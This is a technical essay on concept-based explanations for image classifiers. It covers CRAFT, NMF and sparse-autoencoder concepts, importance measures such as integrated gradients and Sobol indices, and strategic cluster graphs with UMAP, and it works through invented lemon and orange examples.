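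Naming each image's strategy after its most important concept allows at most k strategies, where k is the number of concepts. If k is too small, one concept may cover two things that a person would keep apart. If k is too large, a single cue may be spread over several concepts, none of which looks important by itself.

Zhang and colleagues varied k, the number of concepts, from 5 to 50. With more concepts, the network more often gave its original answer when they fed it the reconstructed activations. This is a reason to choose a large k, but people have to look at every concept. Measures of cluster quality don't show which k is best either. In *Clustering for Explainability*, Lambert, Soni and colleagues used two methods to group the channels of a ResNet-50 within single images. Going from three concepts to nine made the groups less distinct with one method and more distinct with the other.

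### Whether a concept is one thing to a viewer

The mathematics guarantees a direction, but that direction may not mean anything to people. To test whether people see one thing in a concept, researchers usually show them several patches from it and one intruder from outside it. In the study by Ghorbani and colleagues, 30 participants picked the intruder from six images 99 per cent of the time for ACE's concepts and 97 per cent for hand-labelled concepts.

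Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT's concepts by showing people five crops, one of which came from a different concept of the same class. Machine-learning experts found the intruder 70 per cent of the time and laypeople 61 per cent, when guessing would give 20. With sub-concepts, experts found it 75 per cent of the time and laypeople 67 per cent, and only the laypeople's improvement was statistically significant. These scores are lower than ACE's 99 per cent, but they don't show that ACE is better, because the two tests used different images and different rules for choosing the intruder. The CRAFT test is closer to an analyst's task, which is to tell apart several concepts within one class.

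Zhang and colleagues showed 157 participants pictures with a highlighted region and asked which of five concepts from the same class the region belonged to. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, participants were right 74 per cent of the time when the concepts came from NMF, 66 per cent when they came from k-means clustering and 38 per cent when they came from PCA. NMF clearly beat PCA in all three of the study's set-ups, but its lead over k-means was significant in only one. The study is therefore a good reason to avoid PCA, but a much weaker reason to prefer NMF to k-means.

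In the same ResNet-50 test, the PCA group was right half as often as the NMF group but about as confident (78 per cent in both cases). People's feeling that they understand a concept is therefore poor evidence that they do.

Recognising a concept is also easier than naming it. Ghorbani and colleagues asked participants to describe each concept in one word, and on average 56 per cent used the most common word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". These names are different hypotheses about the network, because a classifier that detects faces would not respond to a person seen from behind. Zhang and colleagues used a computer to compare people's free-text names. They found no significant difference between the extraction methods, including PCA, for the two ImageNet set-ups.

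Concepts can also reflect an image's background. *Cluster Paths* (2025) applied CRAFT to a hair-colour classifier, after a small search over the number of concepts and crop size, and reports that the top concepts reflected yellow walls and dark backgrounds. It also reports that one group of images in warm colours included people with brown hair whom the classifier had called blond. An analyst who named the warm-coloured concept "blond hair" would have missed the likely cause of these mistakes.

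The CRAFT paper also tested whether concepts help people predict what a classifier will do with new images. The score is the accuracy of participants who saw explanations divided by the accuracy of those who saw none, so 1 means no benefit. CRAFT scored 1.53 on spotting a bias in photographs of huskies and wolves, and 1.15 on fossil leaves, which are hard for non-experts to tell apart. The task most like explaining false positives used red foxes and kit foxes and was built around complicated failures. On that task CRAFT scored 0.87, ACE 0.78 and the best ordinary heatmap method 1.00, so participants did somewhat worse with concepts than without explanations. This result comes from a single pair of classes, in a study by CRAFT's own inventors.

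### Whether retraining gives the same concepts

Sparse autoencoders have become popular because they scale to very large collections of activations and reconstruct them well. Since 2025, several papers have examined whether training one twice gives the same concepts. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained each method four times on the same data, changing only the random seed that sets the starting values. They report the average cosine similarity of matched concepts, so higher values here mean more consistent concepts. The figures below are for 2,000 concepts from DINOv2, a large vision network trained without class labels.

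| Method | Stability across runs | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Standard sparse autoencoder | 0.71 | 84% |
| TopK sparse autoencoder | 0.54 | 90% |
| Semi-NMF (a version of NMF that allows negative activations) | 0.93 | 67% |
| Relaxed archetypal sparse autoencoder | 0.93 | 89% |

TopK keeps only the K largest coefficients for each input. The researchers take its average of 0.54 to mean that roughly half the concepts reappear in a rerun and half are new. The same average could also arise if every concept came back noticeably altered. Either would make it awkward to name strategies after concepts. In one example, the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had no counterpart in another, where the closest match had a similarity of 0.58.

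*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) supports the finding with a theoretical argument that different runs are likely to give different concepts and coefficients. *FaCT* (2025) found somewhat better agreement, 0.76 and 0.70 at two depths of the image network DenseNet-121, but it compared runs that allowed different numbers of active concepts and did not isolate the effect of the seed.

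The archetypal version in the last row restricts each concept to a weighted average of real activations (in practice, of 32,000 cluster centres), and the relaxed variant allows a small deviation. This appears to combine the repeatability of NMF with the accuracy of a sparse autoencoder, but *Aligned Training* (2026), citing concurrent work by the same authors, attributes the gain to starting every run at the same point rather than to the restriction. The published pseudocode makes this plausible, because it sets the initial concepts to the first k centres on a fixed list, so two runs with the same list begin with identical concepts. Agreement between such runs is useful for reproducing an analysis, but it is weak evidence that the network itself singles out those concepts.

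A sparse autoencoder computes the coefficients in one pass through its encoder. A newer method, proposed by Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond SAEs*, instead solves a small optimisation problem for every input. Across four vision and language settings, this made the concepts 17.6 per cent more consistent between seeds than the average of six sparse autoencoders, and the coefficients 35.9 per cent more consistent. For grouping images, the coefficients matter at least as much as the concepts, since they determine which images count as similar.

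Some concepts are more stable than others. In language models, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found a large set of concepts that recur across seeds and a smaller set that do not. The recurring set nearly vanished when the network had random weights instead of trained ones. The paper also warns that concepts which don't recur can still receive plausible explanations, so a convincing name doesn't show that a concept would reappear in a second run. An analyst could rerun the extraction and keep only the strategies whose concepts recur, although nobody has shown that the proportions of recurring and non-recurring concepts are the same for image classifiers.

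A method can find the same concepts on every run and still find the wrong ones. Fel and colleagues tested this in their 2025 paper with collages of four objects drawn from a known set of 9 to 20. They extracted as many concepts as there were objects in the set, then measured how accurately the best single concept indicated whether each object was present. On ResNet-50 activations, semi-NMF reached 83 per cent, the TopK autoencoder 82, k-means 76 and the archetypal autoencoder 96. If every object is equally common, always answering "absent" would be right between 56 and 80 per cent of the time, depending on the size of the set. Semi-NMF, which was very stable on DINOv2, therefore did only modestly better than always answering "absent".

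## Measuring how much each concept counted for one image

A concept may have no effect on the class score even if it reappears on every run, looks like one thing to viewers and corresponds to a real object. The grass around a St Bernard, for example, may not affect the score. The concept coefficients measure only presence, so to group images by decision strategy, we also need to measure how much the network used each concept.

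A concept's presence and its importance are easy to confuse, because a person who recognises a concept may assume it mattered. In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues call this confirmation bias and give it as the reason for estimating importance separately. *SketchXplain* (2026) makes the same distinction for networks that first predict a set of named concepts and then predict the class from them. It takes the concept prediction as a sign of presence and the sensitivity of the class score to that concept as a sign of importance.

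### From a class to a single image

ACE, ICE and CRAFT originally gave each concept one importance score for a whole class. From such a score we may learn that peel texture matters more than any other concept for "lemon", but not how much it counted in a particular photograph, where the peel may be out of sight.

This is a serious limitation for false positives because they are usually a minority of the images that the network assigns to a class, so a class-wide score mostly reflects the ordinary members. Fel and colleagues therefore compute importance for each image, which they call local importance. These scores are easy to combine into a class-wide score, but the images' separate reasons can't be recovered from it. To combine them, Fel and colleagues count how often each concept is the most important one for an image, which they call prevalence. *ConSim* (2025), which evaluates explanations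 of text classifiers, instead takes each concept's highest importance among the training samples that the model assigns to the class.

### The concept importance vector

Let s(u) be the class score that the network gives to the activation rebuilt from the coefficients u:

s(u) = g(u·Vᵀ)

Here g is the rest of the network, restricted to the output for the class of interest. The *concept importance vector* φ(u) = (φ₁(u), …, φ_k(u)) has one entry per concept, which measures how much that concept counted towards s(u). There are several ways to calculate it, most of them adapted from heatmap methods by replacing pixels with concepts.

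The simplest is the gradient, which is how fast the score changes when we change one coefficient slightly:

φ_i(u) = ∂s/∂u_i

ACE and ICE use this in a procedure called TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). The gradient only describes tiny changes around the image, and it can be close to zero when the score is already near its maximum, even if the concept helped to bring it there. It also ignores how much of the concept the image contains. *Gradient times input* corrects the second problem:

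φ_i(u) = u_i · ∂s/∂u_i

*Integrated gradients* addresses the first problem as well. It starts from a baseline, usually an activation with no concepts at all, moves in a straight line to the actual coefficients, and averages the gradient along the way:

φ_i(u) = u_i · ∫₀¹ (∂s/∂u_i at αu) dα

*Occlusion* removes one concept and records how far the score falls:

φ_i(u) = s(u) − s(u with u_i set to 0)

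Removing concepts one at a time can miss those that stand in for each other. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, give the example of a face: covering an eye or the mouth may hardly change the prediction, while covering both may change it a lot. Their method, which CRAFT later applied to concepts, uses *Sobol indices*. It multiplies each coefficient by its own random number m_i between 0 and 1, recomputes the score many times, and divides the variance of the results among the concepts. The first-order index is the share due to concept i alone. The total index also includes every interaction that involves concept i:

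φ_i(u) = (average variance of the score when only m_i varies) / (variance of the score when all the m's vary)

Suppose s(u) is the larger of two coefficients, and both are 1. Removing either one leaves the score at 1, so occlusion gives both concepts an importance of zero. The first-order Sobol indices are 0.4 each, and the total indices are 0.6 each. The difference of 0.2 is the interaction between the two concepts, which counts towards both totals.

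### When the score is a sum

The choice of method matters much less in the second-to-last layer, where the class score is linear in the activation. If w is the class's list of weights and b its constant, the score is a·w + b. Replacing a with its reconstruction gives

s(u) = u₁(v₁·w) + u₂(v₂·w) + … + u_k(v_k·w) + b

where v_i·w means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. It measures how much one unit of concept i adds to the class score. The contribution of concept i to this image's score is therefore

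c_i = u_i(v_i·w)

A concept is present if u_i is large. It counts only if v_i·w is also some way from zero.

Because the score is linear, its gradient with respect to u_i is v_i·w everywhere, and multiplying that by u_i gives c_i. Integrated gradients also gives c_i, because averaging a constant gradient doesn't change it. Occlusion gives the same result, because removing concept i removes only c_i from the sum.

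For integrated gradients, the appendix by Fel and colleagues gives half of c_i. The factor of one half appears because the derivation differentiates s(αu) with respect to u, which brings out an α whose integral is one half. Integrated gradients is defined using the gradient of s at the point αu, so the factor should be 1. As a check, the importances should add up to s(u) − s(0), but with the extra factor they add up to only half of that. The error is harmless for grouping because halving every entry halves all the distances and doesn't change any ranking.

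The Sobol index is different even in this case. Each term c_i·m_i has a variance proportional to c_i², so the total index is c_i² divided by the sum of all the squares. Squaring removes the sign, so a concept that lowers the class score gets the same index as one that raises it by the same amount. Dividing by the sum removes the scale, so an image with contributions of 6 and 1.5 has the same indices as one with contributions of 0.6 and 0.15.

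### Two lemons and an orange

In an invented example, a network has no constant term and three concepts (peel, wedge and foliage), whose values of v_i·w for the class "lemon" are 2, 1.5 and 0. It classifies these three photographs as lemons, the last one wrongly.

| Photograph | Coefficients (peel, wedge, foliage) | Importances (peel, wedge, foliage) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | 3, 1, 0 | 6, 1.5, 0 | 7.5 |
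| Lemon among leaves | 3, 1, 4 | 6, 1.5, 0 | 7.5 |
| Orange | 2.5, 0, 0 | 5, 0, 0 | 5 |

When the images are compared by coefficients, the leaves make the first lemon closer to the orange (a distance of 1.1) than to the other lemon (4.0). When they are compared by importance, the two lemons coincide and the orange is 1.8 away. Grouping by importance correctly ignores the leaves, which didn't affect the lemon score. It also shows that the orange's lemon score came from the peel alone, whereas a class-wide score for lemons would have included the wedge as a reason too.

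Distances between coefficients have another defect. NMF can double all the numbers in v_i and halve all the u_i without changing the reconstruction, so the units of a coefficient are arbitrary. If we halve the foliage vector, the second lemon's foliage coefficient rises from 4 to 8 and the lemons move 8 apart, although nothing about the network has changed. The contributions stay the same because the two changes cancel. (How much this helps on real networks is a matter for measurement, and researchers have made the comparison for prototypes.)

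The methods give these results for the lemon among leaves:

| Method | Peel | Wedge | Foliage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion | 6 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
| RISE | 6.75 | 4.5 | 3.75 |

The gradient can't be used to group images in this layer because it gives every image the same vector. RISE, in the last row, is the average score when we keep one concept in full and weaken the others at random. It ranks the concepts correctly, but it gives the unused foliage 3.75, half of what all the concepts together contribute. For the orange, foliage would get 2.5, so RISE separates the orange from the lemons partly by foliage, which contributed to none of their scores.

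### Deletion, insertion and fidelity

Outside the second-to-last layer, the methods can disagree, so we need a way to tell which is right. Fel and colleagues adapted three tests for this from research on heatmaps.

*Concept deletion* sets the coefficients to zero one by one, starting with the most important concept, and plots the class score after each step. If the ranking is good, the score falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. *Concept insertion* starts from zero coefficients and adds the concepts back, and here a large area is better. (The paper's main text describes the insertion order as increasing, but its proof adds the most important concept first, which is the order that makes sense.) *Fidelity*, or μFidelity, removes random sets S of m concepts. It then measures the correlation between the total importance of each set and the resulting fall in the score:

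correlation over S of ( Σ_(i in S) φ_i(u), s(u) − s(u without S) )

In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests on more than 100,000 images and found steeper curves when they ranked concepts by Sobol index than by TCAV. The 2023 comparison covered eight methods at four depths of a ResNet-50 and averaged the results over ten ImageNet classes. Results on all three tests tended to improve towards the end of the network.

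For the second-to-last layer, Fel and colleagues prove that gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE achieve the best possible result on all three tests. The score is linear in the concepts at this layer, so removing concept i lowers it by exactly c_i, whatever else we have already removed. After n deletions, the score is therefore lowest if we have deleted the n concepts with the largest contributions. Deleting concepts in decreasing order of c_i achieves this for every n, so no other order can produce a smaller area. Likewise, inserting concepts in decreasing order of c_i gives the highest score after every insertion. The published proof uses matroid theory, which describes when always taking the best remaining item leads to the best overall set, but here the argument only requires sorting the concepts by contribution.

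In the theorem for fidelity, if φ_i = c_i, the total importance of a set equals the fall in the score when we remove that set, so the correlation between the two is 1. RISE also reaches 1. It halves each contribution and adds a constant, but all the sets have the same size, so the constant raises every total by the same amount.

A slice of lemon with coefficients (0.5, 3, 0) shows why the gradient isn't on the list. The peel contributes 1 to the score and the wedge 4.5, but the gradient still ranks the peel first. Deleting the peel only reduces the score from 5.5 to 4.5, while deleting the wedge first would have reduced it to 1. Sobol indices give the optimal order as long as no concept lowers the score. If one does, they may rank it too high, because they don't reflect the sign of its contribution.

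These theorems are the main reason to calculate importance in the second-to-last layer. *ConSim* cites them for its choice of gradient times input, and Fel and colleagues use integrated gradients with NMF in this layer for their strategic cluster graph. Their guarantee of optimality covers only how a given set of concepts is ranked. It holds for any set, including randomly chosen directions, so it cannot show that the concepts mean anything. It also depends on defining removal as setting a concept's coefficient to zero. If we measured each coefficient against its average over all lemons instead, an ordinary lemon's peel would get hardly any importance, because nearly all lemons have peel.

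### What the reconstruction leaves out

All three tests use s(u), the score of the reconstructed activation. The network computed its answer from the real one. Let r be the difference between them, so that a = u·Vᵀ + r. The real score is then

a·w + b = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_k + r·w + b

The importance vector doesn't include r·w, the contribution of whatever the concepts failed to capture. This term can be large even if r is small, because the weights may magnify it. For example, an error of 0.1 in one entry of the activation changes the score by 5 if that entry's weight is 50. r·w can also be negligible when r is large, if the missing part has little to do with the class.

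In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) took images that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly, replaced the activations with reconstructions and checked the new predictions. With CRAFT's reconstructions, only 40 per cent of the predictions for the class "train" stayed the same. For "English springer", the predicted class stayed the same, but the probabilities changed considerably.

On ImageNet, ICE reconstructed the activations more accurately than CRAFT (an average squared error of 0.30 against 0.45) but changed the predicted probabilities more. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, was 0.36 for ICE and 0.24 for CRAFT. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't guarantee that the concepts account for the prediction.

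FACE adds this divergence to the quantity that NMF minimises:

½ · (squared reconstruction error) + λ · KL( predictions from A, predictions from U·Vᵀ )

The setting λ determines how much the predictions count. With this change, every reconstruction kept its predicted class in the test of correctly classified images, and the divergence on ImageNet fell to 0.22. The improvement over CRAFT was larger on MobileNetV2, from 0.40 to 0.22. The change can also alter the explanation. For "rabbit", CRAFT's most important concept was the head, while FACE's was the fur on the body. But Bhusal and colleagues tested only correctly classified images, so we don't know how well FACE preserves the predictions for false positives. They also didn't test whether people find the new concepts as easy to understand as CRAFT's.

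Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, reject deletion tests altogether. They argue first that setting a coefficient to zero may not remove the concept completely, or may disturb other concepts. They also argue that deletion can produce activations unlike those that normally occur in the network, which may respond to them unpredictably. This second objection is strong for early layers but weaker for the second-to-last layer, because all that remains after it is a weighted sum, which uses the same weights for any activations. The first objection still applies there, since NMF's concepts can overlap.

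Kumar and Ahuja's alternative uses the explanation to predict the network's output. It multiplies each concept's strength by its importance, adds up the results for each class, and compares the totals with the network's outputs for all classes. They tested seven extraction methods, with five concepts per class, on a ResNet-50 they had adapted to Caltech-101, an image dataset covering about a hundred kinds of object. The error in the predicted probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.88 for CRAFT, 0.63 for ICE and 0.20 for the best method, a sparse autoencoder. They conclude that none of the methods is faithful to the network.

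This test is harder than grouping one class's images requires, because it involves the scores of all classes and an importance vector explains only one. It also puts CRAFT at a disadvantage, because Sobol indices are shares of variance and were not designed as weights in a sum. If we used v_i·w as the weights, the sum would equal s(u) apart from the constant b, and the remaining error would come from the reconstruction. But one explanation that Kumar and Ahuja give for the poor results is that most of the methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class, and these concepts reconstruct other images badly. This applies directly to false positives, such as an orange described in lemon concepts.

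An analyst can at least calculate r·w for each image and check whether it is small compared with the contributions. If it isn't, the importance vector explains only part of the score. Beyond that, there are no true values to check the contributions against, so *CE-FAM* (2025), which examines why a ResNet-50 mistook an indigo bunting for a goldfinch, assesses its concept contributions only by inspection.

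### Why this class and not the other

Even a complete account of the lemon score wouldn't fully explain why the network called the orange a lemon. The network chose "lemon" because its score was higher than the score for "orange", and the same concept may have raised both. Suppose a unit of peel adds 1.9 to the orange score. The orange's peel then adds 5 to the lemon score and 4.75 to the orange score, a difference of only 0.25. A concept that adds nothing to the lemon score can still decide the outcome by lowering another class's score.

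Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, therefore apply integrated gradients to the difference between two class scores. In the second-to-last layer, the importance of concept i for class A over class B becomes

u_i · (v_i·w_A − v_i·w_B)

A positive value favours A and a negative one favours B. They preferred integrated gradients to Sobol indices because they needed the sign.

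Their main example compares "beagle" with "English foxhound", which a ResNet-50 often confuses. One of the ten beagle concepts strongly favoured the foxhound, although its ordinary importance suggested it was evidence for a beagle. Several others raised both scores, so their effects partly cancelled out. For "beagle" and "Rhodesian ridgeback", which the network confuses less often, more concepts clearly favoured the beagle. This fits the idea that the network confuses two breeds when most of its evidence is for the general type of dog they share.

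Visser and colleagues also removed the two top-ranked concepts for each of 202 pairs of classes. This changed the difference between the two classes' scores more than removing random concepts did. The advantage over ordinary importance was clearest for concepts that favoured the competing class. They removed each concept's direction from the real activation to avoid relying on the reconstruction. They still advise caution about the sizes of the importances because NMF loses information, and they trust the signs and the ranking more.

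## The strategic cluster graph

An importance vector describes the evidence for one image. To learn how a network recognises a whole class, an analyst has to compare hundreds of these vectors. Fel and colleagues do this by drawing a map of the class's images, which they call a *strategic cluster graph*.

### Drawing the map

The researchers made their published graphs from a ResNet-50, applying NMF and integrated gradients at its second-to-last layer. Entry i of an image's importance vector φ(u) is therefore proportional to c_i, concept i's contribution to the class score.

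UMAP then turns each vector into a position on the page. It links every image to the ones with the most similar importance vectors, gives closer neighbours stronger links, and moves the points until strongly linked images lie close together. The user chooses the number of neighbours, the minimum distance between points and the number of output dimensions, which *Shapley-based Explainable AI for Clustering Applications in Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis* (2023) lists as UMAP's three main settings. The map's axes have no meaning of their own.

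Each image gets the colour of its most important concept, the one with the largest entry in φ(u). The researchers add example pictures for each colour so that a person can work out what the concept is.

Fel and colleagues point out that the network classified neighbouring images on this map on similar evidence, though their activations may differ. In the earlier example, the two lemons would lie side by side despite the leaves, and all three photographs would have the colour for peel.

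### Prevalence and reliability

Two numbers accompany each colour. Suppose the map contains n images, concept i is the most important one for n_i of them, and the network classified r_i of those n_i images correctly. Then

prevalence of concept i = n_i / n

reliability of concept i = r_i / n_i

The definitions don't specify which images belong on the map. The ten invented images below show how much this choice matters.

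| Image | Importances for "lemon" (peel, wedge, pile) | Top concept | Label | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 1, 0 | peel | lemon | lemon |
| 2 | 5, 2, 1 | peel | lemon | lemon |
| 3 | 7, 1, 0 | peel | lemon | lemon |
| 4 | 5, 0, 1 | peel | orange | lemon |
| 5 | 2, 5, 0 | wedge | lemon | lemon |
| 6 | 1, 5, 0 | wedge | orange | lemon |
| 7 | 1, 0, 6 | pile | lemon | lemon |
| 8 | 2, 0, 5 | pile | lemon | lemon |
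| 9 | 1, 0, 3 | pile | lemon | orange |
| 10 | 0, 1, 3 | pile | lemon | orange |

The network predicted "lemon" for images 1 to 8. Of the ten images, all except 4 and 6 are labelled "lemon". Both sets contain eight images, but they give different results.

| Concept | Prevalence, predicted lemons | Reliability, predicted lemons | Prevalence, labelled lemons | Reliability, labelled lemons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
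| Peel | 4/8 = 50% | 3/4 = 75% | 3/8 = 37.5% | 3/3 = 100% |
| Wedge | 2/8 = 25% | 1/2 = 50% | 1/8 = 12.5% | 1/1 = 100% |
| Pile | 2/8 = 25% | 2/2 = 100% | 4/8 = 50% | 2/4 = 50% |

Among predicted lemons, reliability is *precision*, the share of the network's "lemon" predictions that are right, so the false positives (images 4 and 6) lower it. Among labelled lemons, reliability is *recall*, the share of real lemons that the network classifies as lemons. The missed lemons (images 9 and 10) lower recall, but the false positives don't affect it. The pile concept has the highest precision of the three concepts and the lowest recall.

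The formula for prevalence counts only the images in which a concept contributes most to the score, although Fel and colleagues describe a prevalent concept as one that appears very frequently. A concept that always came second would therefore have a prevalence of zero. The wedge contributed to the score of five of the eight predicted lemons, but contributed most in only two.

### Which images Fel and colleagues used

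The published descriptions don't settle whether reliability is precision or recall. In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues select images by the network's prediction. *LENS Method*, which explains a website built on this work, describes taking the ImageNet images that the network predicted as the class, then computing the importance vectors, the UMAP positions and the colours. Fel and Serre also calculate importance over all images that the network assigned to the class in *LENS Project*, the website's code repository. But neither *LENS Method* nor the repository's description mentions reliability.

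The wording of the 2023 paper fits either reading. Fel and colleagues define a reliable concept as one that is very likely to trigger a correct prediction, which sounds like precision. But they call one concept unreliable for the network "to properly classify a lemon", which sounds like recall, since only a real lemon can be properly classified as one. They also call the points on the lemon map "lemon samples", which could mean either set.

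Selection by prediction seems more likely, given how the same researchers worked before and afterwards. The map also makes more sense that way. When the network called a lemon an orange, φ(u) explains a lemon score that was lower than the orange score, so the image's colour on the map doesn't represent a strategy the network used to reach its prediction. Still, anyone studying false positives should recompute reliability on images selected by prediction and not rely on the published values.

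### Espresso, zucchini and lemon

Fel and colleagues published graphs for three ImageNet classes. They named the concepts themselves after looking at the examples, and they say only that these "appear to be" the main strategies.

| Class | Most important concepts |
|---|---|
| Espresso | coffee in the cup (the most common); bubbles and foam; latte art; transparent cups with foam and black liquid; the handle of the cup |
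| Zucchini | a zucchini in a vegetable garden; the corolla of the flower; sliced zucchini; the spotted pattern on the skin; stacked zucchini |
| Lemon | peel texture (the most common); the wedge shape; a pile of round, yellow objects; green objects hanging on a tree |

Many of these concepts are views of the object that a person would also use, such as a slice of zucchini or the skin of a lemon. The cup handle is more suspicious, because it would look the same if the cup contained tea. The vegetable garden might be a shortcut too, although the concept covers a zucchini growing in the garden. We can't tell from its name how much of the contribution came from the surrounding plants.

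For lemons, peel texture is the most important concept in 90 per cent of the images. The pile of round, yellow objects has a reliability of only 40 per cent. If this is precision, six in ten of the images that the network called lemons mainly because of a pile were something else. If it is recall, the network missed six in ten of the real lemons for which the pile was the most important concept, and the figure doesn't measure false positives.

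The 40 per cent probably comes from a small group. Peel leads in 90 per cent of the images, so the other three concepts share the remaining 10 per cent, or about 130 images if the map contains as many as a full ImageNet training class. If the network classified 40 out of 100 such images correctly, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 50 per cent. With 4 out of 10, the range would be 12 to 74 per cent. The counts should therefore be reported next to the percentages.

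A concept with low reliability also doesn't necessarily account for most of the errors. If reliability means precision, the wrong images in the pile group make up at most 6 per cent of all predicted lemons (60 per cent of 10 per cent). If the peel group were right nine times out of ten, its errors would make up 9 per cent. The analyst can find the largest source of false positives by multiplying each concept's prevalence by one minus its precision.

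### From three classes to a thousand

Serre Lab's *LENS Project* is a public website that covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes for a ResNet-50. Each class page shows the ten most important concepts for that class. Each concept has a feature visualisation, an artificial picture optimised to express the concept as strongly as possible. Clicking on it brings up crops of real photographs. The lab lists the handle among the features for espresso and marks it as a bias. The Carney Institute for Brain Science's *LENS*, a short introduction to the site, adds that the network identifies many pictures of bees by the flowers in them, but gives no figures.

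The website ranks concepts by importance, which is each concept's share of the summed class scores of all the images. Unlike prevalence, importance includes contributions from concepts that never come first in an image. If every image's score consisted of 4 from one concept and 5 from another, the weaker concept would have an importance of 44 per cent and a prevalence of zero. It would also have no colour in the cluster graphs, because *LENS Method* colours only concepts that come first in at least ten images.

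LENS also uses cosine similarity to compare each concept's direction with the weights of every ImageNet class. This can reveal that a "lemon" concept points as strongly towards "orange" as towards "lemon". But the similarity doesn't account for how much of the concept a particular image contains, so it can't replace Visser and colleagues' contrastive importance.

The same group has built versions for leaves. Serre Lab's *LeafLineage* has the same kind of pages as LENS for 142 families of living leaves. The concepts for the birch family, for example, include the stem, blade and midrib. Rodriguez, Fel and colleagues extended the work to fossils in *Leaf Lens*, with more than 34,000 images and over 2,000 concepts. The correct family is among the network's top five answers well over 90 per cent of the time, against 3.5 per cent by chance. The site also has UMAP plots, in which each point is a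 concept or a whole family. These plots can show which families the network represents as similar, but not how it reached its answers for different images of one family.

*Fossil Leaf Lens*, by Rodriguez, Fel and colleagues, describes a companion site that applies the network to hundreds of hard-to-identify fossils from the Florissant beds in Colorado and lists the concepts behind each identification. Nobody knows which families these fossils belong to, so reliability can't be calculated. Palaeobotanists can instead mark each suggestion on the site as plausible or not. The network can only choose families it was trained on, so a fossil from any other family will be a false positive for one of them.

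### Colours instead of clusters

The groups in the strategic cluster graph are its colours. Despite the name, building the graph involves no clustering algorithm. The colour changes wherever two concepts tie for first place, even if no gap separates the images there.

Suppose three images have importances of (5.1, 5.0), (5.0, 5.1) and (5.1, 0) for peel and wedge. The classifier used almost the same evidence for the first two, which are only 0.14 apart, but they get different colours. The third is 5 away from the first and shares its colour. So a strategy that combines peel and wedge has no colour of its own, and its images count towards the prevalence of peel or wedge almost at random.

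The top concept also depends on how finely the extraction divides the evidence. If peel contributes 6 and the wedge 4, the image is coloured for peel. A run with more concepts might split peel into coarse texture and shiny texture, each contributing 3. The image would then be coloured for the wedge, although peel still supplied most of the score. Repeating the extraction with different numbers of concepts would show which colours depend on that choice.

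The islands on a published map tend to match the colours but, as with SpRAy's plots, this isn't independent evidence of real groups. The largest entry of an importance vector sets the colour and usually affects the distances most.

The obvious remedy is to cluster the full vectors and colour by cluster. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) shows that this is practical for ImageNet. It applies k-means to vectors of concept strengths and describes each cluster by the strongest concepts at its centre, so combinations remain visible. A random selection of the clusters looked consistent in meaning when inspected by eye. The vectors measure each concept's presence, not its importance, so an analyst looking for strategies would apply the same procedure to φ(u).

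Colouring a map by a separate clustering is already common, as *Cluster and then Embed* notes, so this would be a small change to the graph. The user still has to choose the number of clusters, but SpRAy's eigengap or a mixture model can give a reason for the choice.

The user also has to decide whether the size of the score should matter. Suppose two images have importances of (10, 8) and (5, 4). The proportions are the same, but the vectors are 6.4 apart, further than (5, 4) is from (5, 0). Ordinary k-means might therefore group the lemons by the classifier's confidence instead of its strategy. Dividing each vector by its length before clustering avoids this, but hides the difference between strong and weak evidence. It is worth clustering both ways and comparing the results.

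### Gaps that UMAP creates

The map can show false clusters, whatever the colours represent. UMAP might draw two separate clusters even if the network's evidence for lemons ranges continuously from nearly all peel to nearly all wedge. *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024) traces such false clusters to discontinuities in t-SNE and UMAP, where a tiny change in the data moves a point far across the map.

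This happens with real data. *EmbedOR* (2025) reports that UMAP broke up a continuous path of developing human brain cells, more severely than t-SNE did. The paper promotes a competing method, so its comparisons deserve some caution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025) is closer to the case of image classifiers, because it clusters the activations of a neural network, one that decodes radio signals. Clustering after UMAP produced 1,176 clusters with no clear physical meaning. Clustering without UMAP produced 139 that were easier to interpret, although it left more samples unassigned. The paper suggests that UMAP may have torn continuous regions apart but doesn't prove it.

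The positions of islands can mislead even when the islands are real. In an example in *ClusterGraph* (2024), UMAP placed one cluster far from the rest and another near the middle, although the first was closer to the central cluster in the original data. The arrangement of close neighbours was roughly correct. So a remote island of images on a strategic cluster graph doesn't necessarily represent an unusual strategy.

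UMAP also involves chance. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) ran it repeatedly with the same settings on data about nerve fibres. Points from one class appeared in the middle of another in one map but not in a second. The surrounding class was well connected in UMAP's neighbour graph, so the intrusion came from the layout. Each published strategic cluster graph shows a single projection. Repeating the projection with several random starting points and numbers of neighbours would at least expose gaps that appear only once.

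Rerunning UMAP can't remove a distortion that it produces every time, and switching to another projection method may not help. Bergam and colleagues cite a theoretical result that any method for drawing data in a fixed number of dimensions misrepresents neighbourhoods for almost all inputs. They also cite real datasets with good clusters that t-SNE failed to show, so a map without gaps doesn't prove that the network has only one strategy.

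*Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) therefore advises researchers to cluster the original vectors and use the two-dimensional map only to explore and present data. Another option, similar to SpRAy's, is to keep the neighbour graph that UMAP builds before it draws the map. *Dimensionality Reduction Meets Network Science* (2026) analyses this graph directly with standard tools, such as PageRank, which finds the most central points, and the clustering coefficient, which measures how often a point's neighbours are neighbours of each other.

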